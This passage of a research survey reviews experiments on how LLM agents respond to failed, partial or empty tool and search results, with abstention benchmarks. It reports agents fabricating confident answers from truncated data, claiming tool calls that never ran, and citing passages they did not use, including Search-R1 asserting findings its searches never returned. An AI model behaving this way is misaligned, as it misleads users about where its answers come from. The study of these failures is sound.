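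The first row is needed to read the other two. On its own, 58.8% suggests that agents catch well over half of the wrong values. But agents also treated 26.8% of correct results as a problem, so some of the reactions to wrong values would have happened anyway. A rough correction is possible. Let b be the share of correct results that agents treat as a problem, p the share for faulty results, and d the share of faults that they really detect. If the two kinds of reaction are independent, then

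p = b + (1 − b)d, so d = (p − b) / (1 − b)

This gives d = 0.44 for plausible wrong values and 0.88 for explicit errors. By this estimate, agents missed more than half of the wrong values. The estimate assumes independence, and some of the 26.8% may be mistakes by the labelling model, which agreed with a human on 85.9% of 92 trials.

To check whether the agent still completed its task after a fault, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment, such as the files or bookings, with the state that the same model had reached in a run without faults. Even two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3% of cases, because models do not act identically each time. The match rates after a plausible wrong value (60.4%), a timeout (59.6%) and a renamed parameter (59.2%) were all within this normal variation. Only the loss of a tool clearly did harm, with a match rate of 39.9%.

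That is little comfort for someone who wants an answer from the web. The comparison covers what the agent did to the environment and leaves out what it told the user. If an agent reads a wrong ticket price and repeats it, every file and booking is still as it should be. (Kaynar and colleagues followed such errors through several steps, and the next section takes up their experiment.)

Models that reason at length before acting treated faults as a problem less often than the standard models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They completed the task about equally often. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule. The labels for noticing depend on what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a fault and worked around it without comment counts as having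 missed it.

Kraishan also tested the two Claude models with a prompt asking the agent to check briefly after each call whether the result was what it expected. The agents detected 60.6% of the wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it. This seems to conflict with the earlier benchmark, where instructions to verify the payload cut dishonest answers by more than half. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction has less effect when an agent is in the middle of a longer plan. The type of failure probably matters too. An agent can tell that a payload reading "#Zx!!" is faulty by looking at it, but it can catch a price that is 30% too high only by comparing it with something else, such as an earlier result or a second source.

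Some failed fetches can be recognized from the returned text, but others can't. A bot check returned with status 200 is obvious to anyone who reads it, so an instruction to check the text has a fair chance of working. Last year's price list from a stored copy, or search results from which the server has dropped a filter, may contain no sign of the error.

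## How does a failed fetch become a confident wrong answer?

The most dangerous failures are those in which a tool returns partial data that looks complete. The agent can then do everything else correctly and still give a wrong answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to add up the revenue in a file, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent added those up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

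The agent did the arithmetic correctly, but it was wrong to write "across all rows" because it had no evidence that it had seen them all.

### Thirty tasks with realistic faults

Kaynar and colleagues wanted faults like those of real software, so their agents worked with actual files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it if the first fails. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. The test software triggers one of nine faults at a set point, such as the first time the agent reads a particular file. A retry clears a transient fault half the time and never clears a persistent one.

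The four agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with up to 20 steps per run. Each agent ran three times on every suitable combination of task and fault, for 525 runs per agent and 2,100 in total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the correct ones.

Its "fabricated" label covers any wrong or unsupported value, including the 32,000 above, and its "honest failure" label covers runs that ended without any answer.

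| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are less than five points apart on correct answers, but Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often. DeepSeek gave an honest response in about five out of six of its failures, compared with about half for Haiku.

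The type of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Type | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | persistent | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | persistent | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | persistent | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | transient | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | transient | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
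| Login required | persistent | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ended with an error | persistent | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | persistent | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | transient | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. That conclusion depends heavily on one fault, partial data. Among the other eight faults, the fabrication rate varies only from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models.

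The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low. Of the 324 runs with this fault, 17 never reached the faulty call. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result was a single row that the software could not shorten. That leaves 223 runs in which the agent received incomplete data. If the other 101 runs had a fabrication rate of 10%, the rate among those 223 would be about 51%.

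The published tables cover only runs with a planned fault, so they don't show how often these agents give wrong answers when every tool works. Some of the fabrications must be ordinary mistakes, but the 6.1% for locked databases suggests that such mistakes are fairly rare, at least in database tasks.

### The same failure with a different payload

Different faults occur in different tools and tasks, which makes them hard to compare. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 27 of the tasks. They kept constant which tool failed, when it failed and how long the failure lasted, and changed only what the tool returned.

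| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

A clear denial helped mainly because more agents found the correct answer another way. The share of honest failures hardly changed. An agent that has half of a file may see no reason to look for a second source.

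An empty result was almost as safe as a denial, and the 3.8-point gap could be due to chance given 324 runs per payload. This suggests that a half-loaded web page is more dangerous than an empty one, at least when the information is also available elsewhere. If a user asks which museum in a region is cheapest and the fetch returns only the first half of a price list, the agent can name the cheapest museum in that half, and nothing in the text will contradict it.

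The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers in 37% and 33% of runs, respectively, so it often gave a wrong answer even after a plain denial.

### Accepting the data on first contact

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated more often after few retries than after many. Among runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those that retried three or more times. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2% ended in honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds its answer on that data.

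This comparison is weak because it mixes different faults. Partial data never produces a visible error, so runs with this fault are mostly in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When access was denied or a login was required, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried. Some "honest" runs with many retries may also have ended without an answer because the agent had used up its 20 steps.

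A better test is how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues take the 91% as evidence that the agents accepted the data, but the share that did is probably lower, because an agent can notice a problem and switch to another source without repeating the call. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

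Written reasoning seems to give agents a chance to catch the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues had agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial data it rose from 38% to 52%, and it increased for every model and every fault. Correct answers stayed at about 45%, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faults less often than standard ones, but that experiment compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning.

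An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value had a smaller effect, lowering fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. It worked best on explicit errors: fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when access was denied and from 13% to 7% when a login was required. With partial data it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that believes it has all the rows doesn't think it is inventing anything, so the instruction doesn't apply from its point of view. (Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the agent's work, which the later section on safeguards covers.)

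### Why did explicit errors lead to fabrication here?

The seven faults with an explicit error message led to fabrication in 6.1% to 15.3% of runs, but Sethi and colleagues found almost no dishonest answers after such errors. Several differences between the experiments help explain the discrepancy.

The first is what the agent can do after the error. In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, the agent has no other source for the value, so it can only report the failure or make something up. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates the same moment. It shows a model a request and a fixed record of a failed tool call, then scores the model's report. In the tasks that Kaynar and colleagues use, the agent keeps working after the error and can go wrong at any later step. For example, it might read an older file instead or combine the right figures in the wrong way. Kaynar and colleagues count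 such answers as fabrications, even though the agent did not invent a value to cover up the error.

This is a likely explanation, but Kaynar and colleagues do not report what the agents did in these runs. Workarounds alone also can't explain the fabrication, because denied permission had the highest fabrication rate of the seven explicit faults, although agents rarely found a way around it. The operating system had locked the file, and the experiment normally prevented agents from unlocking it. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Agents that look for a substitute may use a bad one if they can't find anything better.

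The choice of models explains much of the gap. In the payload test, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, which matches what Sethi and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pooled fabrication rate of 16.0% comes from the other three agents, and Llama 3.1 8B accounts for about half of it.

The harm from truncated data depends on whether the remaining data can pass for an answer, which is why the two experiments also seem to disagree about it. With the deployment prompt, truncation was the least harmful silent failure for Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5%, and the most harmful fault for Kaynar and colleagues. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the agent could see that the value was missing, whereas an agent given half a table can still calculate a total.

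### One bad page among several

Many questions require more than one page. Suppose an agent reads n pages that came back with status 200, and let u be the probability that such a page is unusable. Each page is usable with probability 1 − u. If the pages fail independently, all n are usable with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, so

P(at least one unusable page) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

Zhang's automatic labels give u = 0.209 for static fetches. With five pages, the probability is 1 − 0.791⁵, or about 69%. The table shows how this probability changes with u. The lowest value of u is Zhang's figure for links in llms.txt files, and the highest is Zhang's figure for the 10,000 most popular sites. The value 0.16 adjusts for the labelling model's tendency to flag too many pages.

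| u | 1 page | 3 pages | 5 pages | 10 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 10% | 27% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.16 | 16% | 41% | 58% | 83% |
| 0.209 | 21% | 51% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.263 | 26% | 60% | 78% | 95% |

Here n counts only pages that returned status 200. If n counted all requests, including those that fail with an explicit error, the share of silent failures would drop to about 12.6%, and the probability for five requests would be about 49%.

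These figures overstate the probability of a wrong answer, because agents recognise some bad pages. If an unusable page leads to a false statement with probability d, the probability of at least one false statement is 1 − (1 − ud)ⁿ. Sethi and colleagues found a dishonest answer after 18.8% of silent failures, and Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 35.2% of runs with partial data. With these rates as rough values for d, the probability for five pages is 18% and 32% respectively. Neither experiment used real web pages, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

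The formula also assumes that pages fail independently, and they often don't. In Zhang's data, 35 of the 36 pages from the publisher MDPI were unusable. An agent that takes five articles from one publisher will probably get all of them or none. If all five pages always fail together, the chance of at least one unusable page is u, or 21%. But the chance of losing all five is also 21%, compared with 0.04% if they fail independently. Correlation therefore means that fewer sets of five pages are affected but more pages are lost in each, while the average share of unusable pages stays at about one in five.

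Redundant sources help when any one page is enough. If five independent pages all state the museum's ticket price, the agent lacks the price only when all five fail, which is the 0.04% case. If the user wants to compare ticket prices at five museums, the agent needs a page for each one. Redundancy also helps less when several sites copied the same outdated price or use the same bot filter.

People often estimate an agent's chance of completing a task by multiplying the success rates of its steps. *Less Is More* (2026) notes that an agent with a 90% success rate per step would complete a 4.8-step task about 60% of the time. The study's own agent, which ran on Qwen 72B, succeeded 25.0% of the time, which would imply a success rate of about 75% per step. The paper acknowledges that it did not test compounding separately from other causes.

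Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, appear to contradict this. They prove, within a mathematical model of tool use, that total distortion grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. Both can be true, because the expected number of unusable pages also grows in proportion to the number of pages fetched, from about 1 when an agent fetches 5 pages to about 2 when it fetches 10, while the chance that every page is usable falls from 31% to 10%. Which measure matters depends on the task. One wrong price does little harm to a long survey of museums, but it can ruin an answer about which museum is cheapest.

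### How a wrong value reaches later steps

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests the effect of a single early error by running the same tasks with and without one wrong value in the first tool call. For example, if the agent asked for the weather in London, the test software requested Manchester instead. The agent then received a valid report about the wrong city, much as a web agent may receive a normal page that is not the one it asked for.

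Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, the error rate was 52.4% without the altered value and 74.5% with it. Among pairs whose altered run had no technical errors, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. An agent could pass only by noticing the problem and repeating the call with the right value. The 52.4% rate was high partly because the prompt didn't include the names of the tools' parameters.

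Gurram also had three language models judge the same answers, and by their ratings the error rate rose by only 2.5 points. The judges had a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the correct figures, so, like most users, they could not tell whether a temperature was right.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how bad values affect longer plans. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Each task takes at least five different tool calls, and the agent has to search for suitable tools as it goes. In some tests, the benchmark replaced tools the agent needed with substitutes that returned an error message, returned an impossible value with no error message (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or did something related but different. At least one way to complete the task always remained.

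Silent failures led to the lowest accuracy for all four models in this comparison. Agents passed the false value to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B), but never passed on an error message. The false values were impossible ones, so the problem isn't limited to errors that look plausible. The benchmark also rejects any call that contains such a value, which warns the agent, whereas a real search engine would accept the word "tuna" and return results.

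After receiving an error message, some agents looked for the next tool as if the failed call had supplied what they needed. This may be how some of the explicit errors in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues led to wrong answers.

Performance fell most when recovery required a long route. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when no tools were replaced, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest one. These drops reflect both the faults and the loss of easier routes, so they don't measure the effect of silent failures alone.

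The fault may determine whether an agent's plan goes wrong, but the model strongly influences whether the user then gets a confident wrong answer. In failed runs without replaced tools, GPT-5.4 reported in 77.3% of cases that it could not determine the answer. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 58.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended without an answer (90.8%). Replacing tools made failures more common but largely did not change how each model failed.

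Newer models have the same weakness. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks in which a tool fails once or permanently. Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when there was no fault, 49.0% when a tool returned an error once, and 5.75% when a tool once returned a well-formed but wrong result. A prompt that warned of possible faults raised completion to 75.5% with the error, close to the fault-free rate, but only to 27.75% with the wrong result.

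Such errors can be hard to trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared much later. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) attributes many failures of six research agents to early mistakes that carried forward and to anchoring, which means holding on to a first impression. But an error does not always lead to a wrong answer, since *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports at least one error in 36.9% of successful research runs.

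### When the agent disregards or never gets the evidence

An agent can also give a wrong answer after a successful fetch, by ignoring what the tool returned. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that require a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value that differed from what the model was likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price, so the answer showed whether the model used the tool's value or its own.

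The best model, Grok 4.3, used the tool correctly on 86.33% of the questions. Most of its failures came from not calling the tool (11.80%), and it ignored the result on 1.74%. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result between 0.67% and 5.48% of the time. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 70B, at 11.17%, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 30.43%. By a stricter automatic count, the median among the 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and market values may compete with the tool's figures.

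Sometimes the agent claims to have used a tool that never ran. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the program around the model. When some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the program accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the call. In Soni's study, two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, also gave plausible values and attributed them to a tool without making a valid call, though for Mistral the software that reads tool calls may be part of the cause.

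Most current models, then, trust a tool's result over their own memory. This is right when the tool works, but it makes partial data dangerous when the tool fails. Soni's benchmark rewards this trust even when a value looks strange, so an agent may lose the point if it suspects a broken tool because a share price is far from what it remembers. The benchmark by Sethi and colleagues rewards suspicion, because every payload in it is unusable. An agent could do well on either benchmark without being able to tell a surprising but correct value from a faulty one.

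## What do agents do when the search finds nothing relevant?

Most search tools return passages even when none are relevant, and many agents answer from them. In an experiment from October 2026, three of seven agents usually answered "unknown" once the tool reported that it had found nothing. The other four mostly kept answering.

### Why a ranked search always returns something

A typical search tool gives every passage in its index (its stored collection of text) a score for the query and returns the five or ten passages with the highest scores. BM25, a standard scoring formula, works roughly like this for a query q and a passage d:

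score(q, d) = sum, over the words t in q, of rarity(t) × weight(t, d)

The rarity is high for words that occur in few passages, and the weight grows with the number of times the word appears in d. The scores show which passages match best, but not whether any matches well enough. If the index contains nothing about the small-town museum, a query for its adult ticket price will return passages about tickets at other museums.

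A minimum score would not solve this. Scores add up over the words of the query, so an irrelevant passage can score higher on a long query with rare words than the right passage does on a short query.

The retrieved passages rarely show that a question has no answer either, because people seldom write down that a fact is unknown. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for the unanswerable questions gave any sign that they had no answer. The models abstained on 89% to 99% of the questions when all the relevant evidence suggested there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support one. These were different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark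 for research agents, describes the agent's problem as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist".

### An index with holes in it

Chandradevan and colleagues tested what happens when the search tool withholds its passages and reports a miss, which they call a refusal. They ran 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA twice each against an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. One run used the complete index. In the other, the tool filtered out the articles that support the answer and any other passage that contained it. None of the 266,969 passages that agents saw in the filtered runs contained the answer, so a correct answer had to come from the model's memory.

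The agents could search up to eight times. All but one had a system prompt that told them to use the search tool and to reply "unknown" if they could not answer. Search-R1, a small model whose developers had trained it to search by rewarding correct answers, kept its own prompt.

In the table, "ordinary" means the tool returned its best passages, and "refusal" means it returned a short explanation that it had found no reliable results. The figures are averages over the two sets of questions, with the supporting articles removed.

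| Agent | "Unknown": ordinary → refusal | Wrong answer: ordinary → refusal | Right from memory: ordinary → refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% |

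The remaining runs ended without a final answer, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with Sonnet 5.5. The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also rarely abstained, though the refusal raised its abstention rate on HotpotQA from 9% to 21%.

With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers contained text copied from an irrelevant passage. In the museum example, the agent would give another museum's price.

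For the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5 together, the refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku abstained on 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions.

Search-R1 searched more often after a refusal and almost never gave up. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning reported a finding that its searches had not returned. After four refusals in a row and no other results, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true in *Hamlet*, but it did not come from the search. Chandradevan and colleagues point out that Search-R1's training never rewarded the answer "unknown".

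When the search found nothing relevant, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. Sonnet first searched more, averaging 4.3 searches instead of 2.2 on Natural Questions, while Opus searched about as often as usual.

### Which message works best?

Chandradevan and colleagues compared five messages. The averages below cover the two Qwen models and Haiku 4.5.

| What the tool returned | Average abstention | Haiku 4.5, Natural Questions | Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA |
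|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% | 15.6% | 40.7% |
| The same passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| Only the code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% | 25.3% | 74.0% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 34.2% | 80.3% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 69.6% | 91.7% |

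Most of the gain came from withholding the passages. An empty list with no explanation more than tripled abstention, while a warning above the passages had almost no effect. The exact wording mattered mainly for Haiku, whose abstention rate on Natural Questions doubled with the added advice. Saying in the tool's description that it might withhold passages made little difference to Qwen3-8B, the only agent tested this way.

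They also kept the ordinary tool and added a sentence to the system prompt telling the agent that it must answer "unknown" if the results did not support an answer. Abstention for the Qwen models and Haiku rose by about eight points to 32.3%, far below the 83.7% with the refusal. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found a comparable gain from a similar instruction, which raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

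For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction worked better than the explained refusal. The instruction raised their combined abstention rate from 1.4% to 17.3%, while the refusal raised it only to 3.2%. A developer who doesn't know which model will use a tool could combine the two. Chandradevan and colleagues tested the combination only on the Qwen models, where it worked slightly better than the refusal alone, so its effect on the newer Claude models is unknown.

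### How could a search tool detect a miss?

In these tests, the tool knew which questions it could not answer because the researchers had removed the articles themselves. A real tool would have to work this out from its results. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors, including these:

- A small statistical model looks at 14 features of the BM25 scores, such as the highest score and the gaps between scores.
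- A relevance model reads the query together with each passage, and the tool refuses if even the best passage scores too low.
- The language-model judge described earlier checks each passage, and the tool refuses if none passes.

They used separate questions to set the cut-offs for the first two, so that the tool would wrongly refuse on at most 5% of answerable questions. They also tried the relevance model with a limit of 10%. The judge had no such limit. The results are for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions. A question counts as refused if the tool refused at least once while the agent worked on it.

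| Detector | Refused on unanswerable questions | Refused on answerable questions | Agent abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| BM25 scores | 16.0% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Relevance model, 5% limit | 25.7% | 4.3% | 29.2% |
| Relevance model, 10% limit | 46.3% | 8.2% | 45.1% |
| Language model as judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 53.7% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 90.7% |

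How much the false refusals matter depends on how often the index really lacks the answer. Let h be the share of questions it can't answer, r the share of those on which the tool refuses, and f the share of answerable questions on which it refuses. Then

share of refusals that are false = (1 − h)f / (hr + (1 − h)f)

The test used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so h = 0.5. At that ratio, 15% of refusals by the relevance model with the 10% limit are false, as are 32% of the judge's. If the index lacks the answer to only one question in ten, these shares rise to 61% and 81%. An agent may recover from a false refusal by searching again, but one that always accepted the judge's refusals would usually be wrong in this second case. Detectors with these error rates suit a small or incomplete collection better than a search engine that covers most of the web.

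Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that for the agents that respond to refusals, the weak point is the detector and not the agent. This fits the Qwen models, whose abstention rose in step with the detector's success. It fits Haiku less well. On Natural Questions, the relevance model with the 10% limit refused at least once on 64.6% of the unanswerable questions, but Haiku's abstention rose only from 15.6% to 19.8%. Haiku searched about four times per question, so it probably still had passages from its other searches to answer from. Even with perfect refusals, it abstained on only about a third of these questions. (Training an agent to abstain is another approach, which the later section on safeguards covers.)

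### Is it a fault to answer from memory?

After a refusal, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and 43% incorrectly, so a little less than half of the answers they gave were right. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers.

These agents broke no rule under the standard prompt. It called for "unknown" only if the agent could not answer, and a model that remembers the answer can give it. They clearly disobeyed the stricter prompt in most cases, since it required "unknown" whenever the agent had no supporting evidence.

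Whether a remembered answer helps the user depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong one does. Let p be the probability that it is right, v the value of a right answer and c the cost of a wrong one, and count "unknown" as zero. Answering is better on average if

pv > (1 − p)c, or p / (1 − p) > c / v

With p = 0.47, answering is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.9 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true for a pub quiz but not for a question about the dose of a medicine.

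The value of p varies widely with the question and the model. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without search on 3,869 questions. A DeepSeek model answered 36.65% exactly right, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B. On much harder questions, which require long searches, models can rarely answer from memory. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which only some of the agents had found the key evidence. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

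Models' memory for a ticket price is probably worse than the 47% suggests, because prices change and a small museum may barely appear in the training data. Chandradevan and colleagues also left out questions whose answers are plain numbers or years, so their results don't measure how well the models remember prices.

Forbidding a model to use its memory also prevents some correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the passages supplied, then gave it true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs. Without the passages or the rule, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. For instance, it could name Colin Kaepernick's American football team from memory, but replied that it lacked information when the passages didn't contain the answer. An earlier study, *Sufficient Context* (2024), also found many cases where models answered correctly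 even though the retrieved text was insufficient.

The stricter prompt had a similar drawback for Opus 5.5 in the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues. Its correct answers from memory fell from about 41% to 26% of the questions, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%. Most of the new "unknown" replies therefore replaced correct answers. If Opus had withheld the answers least likely to be correct, its wrong answers should have fallen more. Sonnet 5.5 did better, as its correct answers fell by about three percentage points and its wrong answers by about six.

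The calculation so far leaves out what the user believes. Someone who asks an agent with a search tool for a price will normally assume that it looked the price up, and so will check the answer less carefully than they would a friend's recollection. This makes a wrong answer more harmful. Saying that the figure comes from memory reduces the harm, because the user then knows to check it. Chandradevan and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results do not show how often the Claude models told the user where the answer came from.

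Citations can strengthen the false impression. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a fact, usually a date, in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have used its memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation to a passage that now gave a different value. The rate of answering from memory depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% when the date was off by a few years to 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. A model that rejects such an implausible date may be showing good sense, but it should not cite the passage as its source.

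Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that models choose some citations by surface resemblance. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. On two of the three Wikipedia-based question sets, an ordinary Qwen model then cited the altered passage for about one claim in seven, even though the supporting passage was still there. Search-R1 did so about as often. *CiteEval* (2025) also warns that if a source supports only half of a sentence, the citation may lead users to trust all of it.

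Under the strict definition of fabrication, a remembered price is fabricated because the tool did not supply it. The price may still be right and useful, but even then, the suggestion that the agent has just found it is false. For the museum, a good reply would be: "I couldn't find the current price. From memory, an adult ticket used to cost €12, so please check before you go."

### When do agents stop searching?

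Agents seldom stop on their own when there is nothing to find. Chandradevan and colleagues attribute this finding to *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stop when they should instead of acting. Several other benchmarks support the finding, although some use questions that have no answer, which is a different problem from a search that misses an existing answer.

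Access to search can make a model less likely to abstain. In tests by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but average abstention on unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Without it, average abstention fell from about 53% to 50%.

The effect was larger in *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harder questions. Its 889 questions are unanswerable and take several steps of reasoning. One might, for example, ask for the birthplace of the coach who won a World Cup that has not yet taken place. Ten models from 2026 answered the questions with and without search, with their explicit reasoning mode switched off. An answer counted as correct only if the model declined, asked for clarification or objected for the right reason.

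The best model with search, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, did this on 42.9% of the questions and was the only one that search helped overall. Depending on the model, search made 20.4% to 67.3% of the previously correct responses wrong and corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of the others. All ten models did best on questions with a false premise, which a document can contradict, and worst on questions that left out a necessary detail.

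The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if they were valid and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1% this way, but used up its eight searches without replying on 54.8%. Xie, Sun and colleagues did not ask for a final answer when the searches ran out. If a product did, many of these runs might end in honest reports or wrong answers instead. The researchers also found problems in 9 of the 89 questions they checked, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%.

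In these benchmarks, the right response is the same for every agent. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes it depend on what each agent found or already knew. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 answerable questions set in a controlled copy of Wikipedia, where the agent has to find a chain of linked pages. When an agent missed a page, the researchers asked the underlying model for the missing fact directly. If the model knew the fact, they counted it as available, which makes memory a legitimate source in this benchmark.

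Let I be the questions for which an agent lacks some necessary fact, and N the questions it declines to answer. The refusal score combines two shares into an F1 score, with the same formula as in Foley's test of extractors:

recall = |N ∩ I| / |I|, precision = |N ∩ I| / |N|

Of 25 models, mostly from 2025, Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best refusal score, 53.95%, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 50.5% correctly, with a refusal score of 8.89%. Grok-4 was equally accurate and had a refusal score of 37.63%, so an agent can be as accurate as GPT-5 without being as overconfident.

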